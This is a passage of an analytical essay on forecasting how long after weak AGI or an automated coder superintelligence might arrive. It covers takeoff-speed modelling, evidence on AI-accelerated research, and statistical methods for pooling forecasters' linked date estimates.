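The two models' values of *b* aren't fully comparable. In the new model, *b* covers only improvements in research taste after AI has taken over all the research, with no extra computing power and no better coding. The simulations also include growing computing power, so for the same *b* they reach ASI sooner than the old model would. The added computing power also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, since it can keep progress going when it would otherwise stall.

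### Time to train the next model

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project made another change that slows takeoff. The model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better training method, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

With a *b* of 0.7 and a first doubling of four months, the tenth doubling would take only about five days. If each doubling needs a new training run of at least a month, the first ten doublings take about 16 months instead of 13. Every later doubling also takes a month, so progress stays exponential and never reaches infinity in a finite time. Such a minimum hardly affects a five-year gap but could double a gap of a few months.

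*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the "generation time", the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. It also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. A forecaster can therefore expect AI progress to accelerate for years without expecting superintelligence within months of the first milestone.

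One of the group's forecasters also limited the gap between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts. The forecaster set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for steps that can't be hurried. Each run also had a randomly chosen maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. Because these limits apply whatever the date of the Automated Coder, they probably make the gap depend less on that date.

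### Early arrival as evidence of fast progress

In the AI Futures Model, an early first milestone usually comes with a shorter gap. The argument for this has three premises.

1. Some of the same facts about AI determine the speed of progress both before and after the first milestone. Examples are how much AI helps with research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
2. We don't yet know these facts.
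3. If they favor fast progress, the first milestone will tend to come early and the gap will tend to be short.

An early first milestone is then evidence that the facts are favorable, so it should make us expect a short gap.

A simplified version of the model supports the first premise. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the two parameters that can most delay the automation of AI research are how strongly the returns to software research diminish and how slowly automation spreads as AI gets better. Severely diminishing returns also make *b* large, so they should both delay the first milestone and slow the progress that follows it.

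The AI Futures Project reports the strength of this pattern for the superhuman coder, an older and stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below the AI 2027 model's value, compared with 17% of all runs. This result comes partly from the group's assumption that parameters for coding and research taste tend to be high or low together, so the 35% isn't independent evidence that they do.

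A rough calculation shows what this does to the gap. The model gives a 26% chance of ASI within a year of the Automated Coder. Suppose 80% of the runs with a *b* below 0.7 reach ASI that fast. To make the total 26%, about 15% of the other runs must do so too. If the share of fast runs is 35% instead of 17%, the chance of ASI within a year becomes

0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 15% = 38%.

Even if all the fast runs reached ASI within a year, the result would be only 42%. The calculation treats the two coding milestones as one and assumes that an early date changes only *b*, so the model's actual figure could be higher. Still, an early milestone seems to make a one-year gap considerably more likely, but not the expected outcome.

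### Reasons to expect the opposite

Kokotajlo doubts that the model has the direction of this relationship right. If the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by then. The first methods to reach the milestone will also probably waste much of that power, leaving AI plenty of room to make itself more efficient. Kokotajlo therefore tentatively suspects that a late first milestone could lead to an extremely fast takeoff, but wants to think about it more.

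If a company's computing power doubled every year, an Automated Coder in 2037 would have about 1,000 times as much as one in 2027. But this depends on why the Automated Coder was delayed. If researchers had plenty of chips and lacked one important idea, the chips would be ready when someone found it. If the delay came from a shortage of chips, money or electricity, there would be no such stockpile. And if ideas get harder to find very quickly, even a thousandfold increase might not produce much progress. The AI Futures Model already includes growing computing power and still usually pairs late dates with slow takeoffs, so anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's argument must think that the model underestimates either the stockpile or its effect.

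An early date may also be followed by a longer gap if the first milestone turns out to be easy. An Automated Coder that needs only a one-month time horizon would arrive sooner than one that needs a horizon of many years, but its research taste would probably be worse at that point, leaving more work for the second stage. So early dates tend to come with short gaps when the uncertainty is about the speed of progress, and with long gaps when it is about the difficulty of the milestone.

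This matters even more for Metaculus's weak AGI, whose official date may depend on performance in an Atari game or on whether anyone runs the right Turing test. If superintelligence comes in 2031 regardless of when weak AGI does, a weak AGI date of 2027 leaves a four-year gap and a date of 2029 leaves a two-year gap. The AI Futures Project's results therefore don't transfer directly to Metaculus's question. The gap probably depends less on the date of weak AGI than on the date of the first milestone in the project's model, and the dependence may even be negative.

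Political reactions could also lengthen the gap after an early arrival. The group's forecasts since mid-2026 assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, but a surprisingly early milestone might lead governments or companies to slow down. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could catch up.

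### How strong the feedback is so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

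thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's view that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

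The result depends somewhat on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got figures between 1.1 and 2.9 from other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report in Spanish, adds that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

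METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. However, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. These findings can both be partly right, since a company can spend more on things other than training compute, such as staff, data and experiments.

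If the acceleration lasts, it is an example of a shared cause. Suppose that at the old rate the first milestone was four years away and superintelligence another four. Each wait would be about three years at 1.3 times the old rate, two years at twice the rate, and 16 months at three times the rate. A forecaster who is unsure which rate is right should therefore pair early dates with short gaps.

We can infer much less about *b* from the estimate. *b* compares one doubling of the rate of progress with the next, and the rate has roughly doubled only once, so we would have to see how long another doubling takes. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, so progress could accelerate further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

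Naam is much more skeptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares time horizons on benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the AI could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the original AI 2027 scenario's figure was more than 100 times too high.

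A large but constant difference would mostly affect the date of the first milestone and could leave the gap after it unchanged. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Slower growth would delay the first milestone and probably lengthen the gap too. If AI's ability to do real research improves slowly, each round of self-improvement also adds less to the next, so progress may not keep accelerating.

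Naam's data and METR's estimate are compatible. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that reliably completes 15-minute tasks could save a researcher a lot of time. That doesn't mean the same AI could soon run the research alone, which the third stage of the AI Futures Model requires. However, METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Naam's strongest evidence is about the trend, but it covers only a few months at one company. Naam's data are therefore a good reason to doubt that the gap will be only a few months, but too weak to rule that out.

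### What each view does to a forecast

The choice between these views can change a forecast by years. The table below shows the median date for superintelligence if weak AGI arrives in January 2027 or in November 2029. It uses Metaculus's mid-2026 forecasts for weak AGI and for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, again modeled as bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The second and third rows assume correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 between the weak AGI date and the gap on that scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise together exactly. These correlations, and the doubling and halving in the last two rows, are only illustrations.

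| View | Weak AGI in January 2027 | Weak AGI in November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| The gap doesn't depend on the date | May 2029 | March 2032 |
| Shared causes make the gap longer after a late date | September 2028 | August 2034 |
| Stockpiled computing power or an easy first milestone makes the gap shorter after a late date | June 2030 | February 2031 |
| Feedback is weak, so every gap is twice as long | September 2031 | July 2034 |
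| Progress stays twice as fast as the crowd assumed, so every gap is half as long | March 2028 | January 2031 |

Only the second and third rows are about dependence. The last two rows change the length of the gap for every arrival date, and the last row applies only to someone who thinks the crowd hadn't already allowed for the acceleration.

The dependence also determines how much the arrival of weak AGI should change a forecast for superintelligence. A 34-month delay in weak AGI delays the median for superintelligence by almost six years in the second row, but by only about eight months in the third. If weak AGI arrives early, a forecaster who takes the second view should therefore move their superintelligence forecast much earlier, while one who takes the third should change it only slightly.

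## Pooling several forecasters without breaking the link between dates

Someone who has decided how the gap to superintelligence depends on the date of weak AGI has a complete joint forecast. But most published forecasts merge many people's answers, and merging can break the link between the dates even if each person's forecast is coherent. Suppose three forecasters are each certain of both dates.

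| Forecaster | Weak AGI | Gap | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2027 | 1 year | 2028 |
| David | 2028 | 10 years | 2038 |
| Elif | 2035 | 2 years | 2037 |
| Median | 2028 | 2 years | 2037 |

The medians in the bottom row don't add up, even though each person's numbers do. Adding the median gap of two years to the median date for weak AGI, 2028, gives 2030, but the median date for superintelligence is 2037. This happens because the median weak AGI date is David's, while the median gap and superintelligence date are Elif's.

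If we treat the three people as three equally likely futures, the medians in the bottom row don't contradict each other, because the medians of a joint distribution don't have to add up. But if the group adopts the median probability for every question, it contradicts itself, because it is then certain that weak AGI arrives in 2028, that the gap is two years, and that superintelligence arrives in 2037. Majority answers to yes-or-no questions can conflict in the same way. Majorities expect weak AGI by 2028 (Carla and David) and a gap of at most two years (Carla and Elif), but only Carla expects superintelligence by 2030.

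Financial forecasters have the same problem with linked measures of risk. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) tests a remedy on forecasts from 90 methods. It chooses the deepest, or most central, pair of forecasts instead of taking a separate median for each measure. Both numbers come from the same method, so they are consistent. The deepest pair of date and gap would likewise come from one person, and would add up to that person's date for superintelligence. The remedy needs more forecasters than we have, since Carla, David and Elif form a triangle with nobody inside it. It also gives a single pair of numbers, not probabilities.

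### Four pooling rules

Suppose forecaster A gives weak AGI an 80% chance by 2028 and forecaster B gives it 10%. With equal weights, the main pooling rules work as follows.

- The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives 45%.
- Quantile averaging averages dates instead. If A's median is 2027 and B's is 2045, the pooled median is 2036, and every other quantile works the same way.
- The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds and takes a root. A's odds are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so the product is 4/9, its square root is 2/3, and odds of 2 to 3 mean 40%.
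- The median takes the middle forecaster's answer, which requires at least three people to differ from an average.

For a forecast with more than two possible outcomes, the geometric rule has a more general form, the geometric pool. It takes the weighted geometric average of the probabilities for each complete future *x*, such as "weak AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2031", and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

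*P*(*x*) = *c* × *P*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ × *P*₂(*x*)^*w*₂ × …

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the individual forecasts, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights, and *c* is the rescaling factor. The weights of all the forecasts add up to 1.

The rules treat extreme answers very differently. The geometric pool gives zero probability to any future that even one forecaster gives zero, so it can't combine Carla, David and Elif at all. Under quantile averaging, one person who gives "never" a 15% chance makes every pooled quantile above 85% "never", even in a crowd of a thousand. In a linear pool of ten people, the same person would add only 1.5 percentage points to "never".

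### Why the order survives

All four rules can keep the pooled forecast from putting superintelligence before weak AGI. For any year, each coherent forecaster's probability that weak AGI has arrived is at least as high as their probability that superintelligence has. The linear pool, the geometric mean of odds and the median never fall when a forecaster raises a probability, so replacing each forecaster's superintelligence probability with their weak AGI probability can't lower the pooled result. The same argument works for quantile averaging, with dates in place of probabilities.

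The argument holds only if the pool uses the same people and the same weights for both dates. Suppose one forecaster gives weak AGI 80% and superintelligence 70% by 2030, and another gives them 10% and 5%. If the first forecaster has 20% of the weight on weak AGI and 80% on superintelligence, the pool gives weak AGI 24% and superintelligence 57%. A site that favors recent answers, as Metaculus does, can end up with unequal weights when people update one question and not the other.

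People who skip questions cause the same problem. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* notes that linear averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. The simplest remedy is to pool forecasts only from people who answered both questions, but on Metaculus this excludes most of the crowd.

The geometric rule can also make coherent forecasts inconsistent if we pool the probabilities of individual years for each milestone separately. Suppose one forecaster gives weak AGI equal chances of 2027 and 2029, another gives it equal chances of 2028 and 2029, and both give superintelligence equal chances of 2028 and 2029. Each forecaster can be coherent. But each gives zero probability to the other's earlier year for weak AGI, so the pooled forecast puts weak AGI in 2029 while leaving a 50% chance of superintelligence in 2028. We can avoid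 this by pooling the odds that each milestone has arrived by a given year, or by pooling the joint forecasts.

### Multiplying pooled answers

A more common mistake is to pool the probabilities for the date of weak AGI and for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence separately, then multiply the results. Suppose A and B also say how likely superintelligence is within two years of weak AGI, if weak AGI arrives by 2028.

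| | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI by 2028 | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Superintelligence within two years, if so | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Both | 72% | 1% | 36.5% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 45% × 50% = 22.5%. Averaging the joint forecasts gives 36.5%, which is the correct linear pool.

The error comes from counting A and B equally on the second question. That question matters only in futures where weak AGI arrives by 2028, and A gave those futures eight times as much probability as B did. If weak AGI does arrive by then, A has earned eight times B's weight. The chance of superintelligence within two years is then

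8/9 × 90% + 1/9 × 10% = 81.1%,

and 45% × 81.1% is 36.5% again.

The average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance between people's two answers. For two people with equal weights, the covariance is a quarter of the product of the differences between their answers, here 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ 4, or 14 percentage points. Multiplying the averages gives too low a result when the people who expect an early weak AGI also expect a short gap. If A and B swapped their answers about the gap, the correct pool would be 8.5%, but multiplying the averages would still give 22.5%. Multiplying gives the correct result only if the two sets of answers are uncorrelated, for instance because everyone agrees on one of them.

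The same mistake also makes the result depend on which question comes first. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give an example with two forecasters and two events. Averaging the chances of the first event, and then the chances of the second given the first, puts the probability of both at 30%. Starting with the second event gives 33.3% from the same beliefs. Averaging the joint forecasts gives 36%. Pennock and Wellman also prove that any rule that treats an event and its conditional probabilities separately in this way either sometimes overrides a unanimous group or always copies one person.

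This matters for the mid-2026 Metaculus forecasts, whose consistency depends on how the gap varies with the date. Suppose A and B both think the gap is independent of the date, with A giving a 90% chance of a short gap and B giving 10%, whenever weak AGI arrives. In the linear pool, the chance of a short gap is still 81% after an early weak AGI and only 25% after a late one. The crowd's pooled forecast can therefore make the gap depend strongly on the date even if no member thinks it does. If people who expect an early weak AGI also tend to expect short gaps, as seems likely, independence is too generous an assumption about the crowd. Checking this would require individual forecasters' answers.

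Philosophers and statisticians have criticized the linear pool for this property, according to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017). The geometric pool would keep the date and the gap independent if every forecaster treated them as independent. But Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, doubt that a group should preserve independence that doesn't reflect the causal relations between the events. In the example, the new dependence is useful because an early weak AGI is a reason to trust A more.

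### Pooling before or after the news

A pooling rule can be consistent in two ways. If it has the marginalization property, pooling the joint forecasts and then extracting the forecast for one date gives the same answer as pooling the forecasts of that date alone. If it is externally Bayesian, the pooled forecast is the same whether people learn some news before or after they pool their forecasts.

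The linear pool has the marginalization property, and the alternatives are limited. Dietrich and List review a theorem from Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) about rules that set an event's pooled probability using only people's probabilities for that event. If such a rule preserves unanimous forecasts and there are at least three possible futures, it must be a linear pool with the same weights for every event. This rules out giving a chip expert extra weight on one date and an economist extra weight on the other.

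The theorem assumes that the group needs a probability for every combination of events. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) drops this assumption. Rules other than the linear pool can then work if the events conflict only in pairs, as "superintelligence by 2030" conflicts with "no weak AGI by 2030". But if the events include three that cannot all be true, although any two can, only linear pools remain under a somewhat stronger condition on preserving agreement. Statements about a date, a gap and their sum include such a trio: weak AGI by 2028, a gap of at most two years, and no superintelligence by 2030. Majorities of Carla, David and Elif accept these same three statements.

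One could instead pool only the basic quantities and derive the rest. Dietrich and List develop this approach in the second part of *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*. If the basic quantities are the date of weak AGI and the gap between it and superintelligence, adding their medians would put superintelligence in 2030. This is consistent, but two of the three forecasters expect superintelligence in 2037 or later.

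The linear pool lacks external Bayesianity, so the result can depend on whether we pool or update first. If weak AGI arrives by 2028, averaging A's and B's updated answers about the gap with their old weights gives 50%, while pooling first and then updating the pool gives 81%. Dietrich and List point out that someone could exploit such a difference by choosing when to release information. The difference disappears if we also rescale each person's weight in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that external Bayesianity isn't an appealing requirement when people start from different beliefs, and proposes a weaker one that linear pooling can meet.

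The geometric pool has external Bayesianity, as Genest showed in 1984, but lacks the marginalization property. The joint forecasts of A and B illustrate both points. They cover three outcomes: early weak AGI with a short gap (72% from A, 1% from B), early weak AGI with a longer gap (8% and 9%), and no early weak AGI (20% and 90%). The geometric pool gives these outcomes 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. Early weak AGI therefore has a 2/7 chance, or 29%, although pooling that question alone gave 40%. If weak AGI does arrive early, the pooled chance of a short gap is 50% whether we pool before or after the news, so A gets no extra weight for having given early weak AGI a higher probability than B did.

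| Rule | Can keep the dates in order | Pooling one date alone matches pooling the joint forecast | Pooling before or after news gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | Yes | Only if the weights change with the news |
| Quantile averaging | Yes | Has no standard joint version | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | Yes | No | Yes, for a single yes-or-no question or the joint version |
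| Median | Yes | No | No, except for a single yes-or-no question |

The median fails on joint forecasts because the medians for the possible futures can add up to less than 100%. Suppose three people consider three possible futures, and each gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. The median is 10% for every future, so the total is 30%.

Genest proved in 1984 that a pooling rule with both kinds of consistency must either override unanimous forecasts or follow a single person, so no acceptable rule has both. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley objected to judging rules by such inconsistencies, as did Genest and Zidek in their 1986 review. They argued that a pooled forecast isn't one person's belief and so doesn't have to behave like one.

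Asking why the forecasters disagree is more useful. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that each rule gives the correct probability under particular assumptions. Averaging is right when one of several alternative accounts applies and each forecaster's probability belongs to one of them. The geometric mean of odds is right when, for example, forecasters repeat the same evidence. Multiplying the odds without taking a root is right when all forecasters start from 50% and have independent evidence.

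Dietrich and List instead prefer geometric pooling when people share all their information. They think linear pooling can be fair but isn't justified as a way of using evidence. Most AI forecasters see much the same public evidence, but A and B may still disagree because A thinks AI research will soon speed itself up and B doesn't. If either account is roughly right, the linear pool fits their disagreement better, and it lets us use the arrival date to judge which account to trust.

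Forecasters' answers to several questions, taken together, can also show whom to trust before any outcome is known. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a critique of linear pooling, describes a caller who asks two professors where Richard Nixon legally resides and whether he is an extraterrestrial. It concludes that the caller should give one professor all the weight. Averaging only the residence answers would ignore what the extraterrestrial answers reveal about each professor's reliability. Likewise, someone who gives superintelligence a higher chance than weak AGI by 2030 may have misread one of the questions, and neither answer alone would show this.

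### Which rule predicts best

A consistent rule can still predict badly. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, the events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. Such averages tend to be underconfident, because averaging doesn't account for the different things people may know. If two people start from 50% and independent evidence takes each of them to 90%, the combined odds are 81 to 1, or almost 99%, but the linear pool still gives 90%.

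Extremizing is meant to correct this by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power. A power of 2 turns 80% into 94%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason to extremize: random errors near 0% or 100% push the average toward 50%, because probabilities can't go past those limits. This second problem doesn't affect the median.

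Extremizing has worked well on geopolitical questions. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that an extremized geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and several more complicated rules. The best extremizing power lay between 1.161 and 3.921, which is a wide range. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that choosing the power gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom.

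Using 50% as the starting point is also a problem for dates. Suppose everyone begins with a 5% chance of superintelligence by some year, and independent evidence takes two people to 20% each. Tammet and colleagues' formula gives a combined chance of 54%, because both people found reasons to raise their forecasts. Extremizing away from 50% by squaring the odds lowers the chance to 6%. If we extremize the chance of arrival by every year this way, the spread of dates shrinks but the median doesn't move, because 50% stays at 50%.

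Extremizing can also break the link between dates. Squaring the odds turns the pooled 45% for an early weak AGI into 40%, and the 81.1% for a short gap after it into 95%. Multiplying these gives a 38% probability of both, but squaring the odds of the pooled 36.5% for both gives 25%. Anyone who extremizes must therefore choose which probabilities to adjust and derive the others from them.

Quantile averaging is another remedy for underconfidence. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) shows that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as the linear pool but a narrower distribution, and presents evidence in favor of the method from professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation.

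Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found the opposite problem. Cooke used 49 studies in which 530 experts had estimated quantities from their own fields whose true values were known. A statistical test of fit to the true values rejected the averaged quantiles at the 5% level in 28 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool in only two. Each study had only 7 to 21 such quantities, so passing the test proves little, but failures in more than half of the studies are hard to attribute to chance.

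The difference probably comes from how much the forecasters disagreed and how well they judged their own uncertainty. The spread of averaged quantiles doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are, and only 26% of Cooke's experts passed the same test individually. Forecasts of AI dates, which can differ by decades, seem closer to Cooke's cases than to professional forecasts of next year's inflation.

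The median does well on single questions. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments with thirty forecasts per question, it generally beat the mean, which is more sensitive to outliers. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool if the experts are independent and well calibrated. But separate medians of dates and gaps may still not fit together. A group worried about outliers could instead drop a few people's entire joint forecasts and average the rest, which keeps each remaining person's date with that person's gap.

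More complicated rules don't reliably do better. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes an older judgment that simple averages do about as well as fancier methods or better, though it also discusses the linear pool's underconfidence. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a review reporting that most applications still focus on the linear pool.

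### Whether these results carry over to AI dates

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and pooling may help less with AI dates. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that in geopolitical tournaments, simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, the random errors that differ from person to person. It can't remove an error that everyone shares. All four rules give a result between the lowest and highest individual answers, so if everyone's date is too late, the pooled date will be too.

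Forecasters have made such a shared error about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters" with excellent records. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Extremizing would have made the error worse; squaring the odds, for example, turns the experts' 8.6% into 0.9%.

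The tournament still gives some support for pooling. On the 38 questions that had resolved, which also covered climate technology and weapons, taking the median improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. But the pooled forecasts didn't beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. The median also wasn't compared with other pooling rules, so we can't tell whether the linear pool or another rule would have done better.

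Giving more weight to people with good records may not fix a shared error in long-range forecasts. Weighting experts by their performance gave the best combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies, but Cooke calculated the weights from the same questions used for the comparison. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks, so weighting by it would have done little to settle the long-range disagreements. The experts did much better than the superforecasters on the four AI benchmarks, but those results all reflect the same fast progress and are weak evidence for how to weight forecasts of a date in the 2040s.

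For linked dates, an equally weighted linear pool of complete joint forecasts therefore seems the best default. The case for it rests more on consistency than on past accuracy with AI dates, because superintelligence forecasts have no track record. Each person gives a forecast for weak AGI and forecasts of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence if weak AGI arrives early, midway or late, which is little more than forecasters are usually asked.

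## Combining answers to questions that do not match

The pooling rules in the previous section assume that everyone has answered the same questions. Forecasting sites define AGI differently, but AGI timelines dashboards still average answers from Metaculus, the prediction market Manifold and elsewhere.

In mid-2026, the median dates on two Metaculus questions were 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Their average is 6 April 2029. Judging by the quartiles, the crowd gave weak AGI a 50% to 75% chance of arriving by then, and general AI a 25% to 50% chance. The average is therefore not the median date for either milestone, and nobody has defined a third milestone for which it is.

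Averaging probabilities instead of dates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose weak AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some year and general AI has a 30% chance. If weak AGI comes first, the chance that at least one has arrived by that year is 60% and the chance that both have is 30%. The average, 45%, is the expected share of the two milestones reached by that year, not the chance of any particular event.

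Defenders usually call the average a rough index, like a stock market index, which people follow even though it isn't the price of any share. The average can also be a proper probability for someone who is unsure which definition captures what they care about. If they think each definition is equally likely to be the right one, regardless of when the milestones arrive, then their probability that "AGI in the sense that matters" will have arrived is 45%.

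An index of this kind is easy to misread, though. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the average of the two medians moved about 16 months earlier. Almost all of that change came from the general AI question, since the weak AGI median moved by only 24 days. The average also depends on what happens when a question resolves. If weak AGI arrived and a dashboard dropped the question, reaching that milestone would make the average 19 months later, moving it from April 2029 to November 2030.

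It is safer to keep the questions separate. In *Forecasting AGI*, Ånestrand (2025) tried to find every question about AGI timelines on Metaculus and the prediction markets, and compared them. Ånestrand warned that a system could pass all the benchmarks and still not act independently enough to replace human workers, so even a perfect forecast for one question may not be the one a reader wants.

There is no standard method for merging answers to different questions. In *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, Pettigrew (2022) notes that far fewer methods exist for pooling opinions about different propositions than about the same ones. Pettigrew considers four proposals and argues that none works. With AI milestones, it helps that we often know something about how one relates to another.

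### Differences to remove first

The most obvious difference is in the definitions, which can have a large effect on the answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median by 69 years. Weighting the two answers cannot correct for this difference in definitions.

A second difference is that Metaculus's weak AGI and general AI questions require a public announcement, while its gap question depends on when superintelligence is created. Someone who combines them needs to allow for the delay between creation and announcement, which could be long if the company is secretive.

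The third difference is in what the forecasters assume. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast when milestones will arrive if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as those caused by regulation, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group's older dates may therefore not all be answers to the same question. Metaculus's questions don't assume the fastest feasible development, so the group should give earlier dates than the Metaculus crowd even if both agree about the technology and the milestone.

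Removing the condition requires a forecast of the slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a milestone will be technically feasible by 2030 and, if it is, a 20% chance that politics or caution will delay it past 2030. The chance that it arrives by then is 60% × 80% = 48%. The 20% has to be estimated for futures in which progress is fast enough to make the milestone feasible by 2030. If fast progress alarms governments, the figure might be 30%, which would lower the result to 42%.

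"If nobody slows AI down" can also mean two things. It can limit the forecast to futures in which nobody does. In most of those futures, AI may improve slowly and worry few people, so the dates would be late. It can also mean imagining every future without the slowdown, which gives earlier dates and seems to be what the AI Futures Project means.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the distinction with an election. A forecaster might give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a better chance of winning if nominated than Gavin Newsom just because Democrats would be more likely to nominate a socialist during an economic crisis, which voters would blame on the Republicans. That doesn't mean nominating her would improve the party's chances.

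One can now ask an AI forecaster the exact question one wants answered instead of adjusting an existing forecast. In the same post, FutureSearch answered a question in five minutes for $8, and the company has since added forecasts of the second, causal kind. The post also suggests asking an AI to answer a question as intended, even if nobody could write fair rules for resolving it.

But there is less evidence about how well such forecasters handle long-range questions about unusual events. FutureSearch gave a 1% chance to a treaty between the United States and China that would slow AI down and be enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. Its competitor Preseen gave 2.2%. The author wasn't persuaded by these estimates. Even if they are right, they can't replace an estimate of the chance of a slowdown, which could have many other causes.

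### Converting each answer to the same milestone

Once the conditions match, we can convert a forecast of one milestone into a forecast of another by adding the gap between them. The gap has to be a distribution, because adding a single number makes the result too certain.

The invented forecaster gives weak AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2027, 30% in 2029 and 30% in 2032. To forecast general AI, we assume it will follow weak AGI after one year (30%), three years (40%) or eight years (30%), with the same probabilities whichever year weak AGI arrives.

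| Weak AGI | General AI after 1 year (30%) | After 3 years (40%) | After 8 years (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (40%) | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 2029 (30%) | 2030 | 2032 | 2037 |
| 2032 (30%) | 2033 | 2035 | 2040 |

General AI arrives by 2032 if weak AGI comes in 2027 or 2029 and the gap between them isn't eight years. The chance of that is 70% × 70% = 49%. Adding the median gap of three years to every date would have given 70%. If another forecaster gives general AI a 35% chance by 2032, we can average 49% and 35% to get 42%. Unlike the dashboard's average, the 42% is the probability of a definite event.

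However, the result now includes our own opinion about the gap. If we assume gaps of one, two and four years instead of one, three and eight, the 49% becomes 61%. Anyone who publishes a converted forecast should therefore publish the assumed gap too, and preferably show the result for more than one assumption about it.

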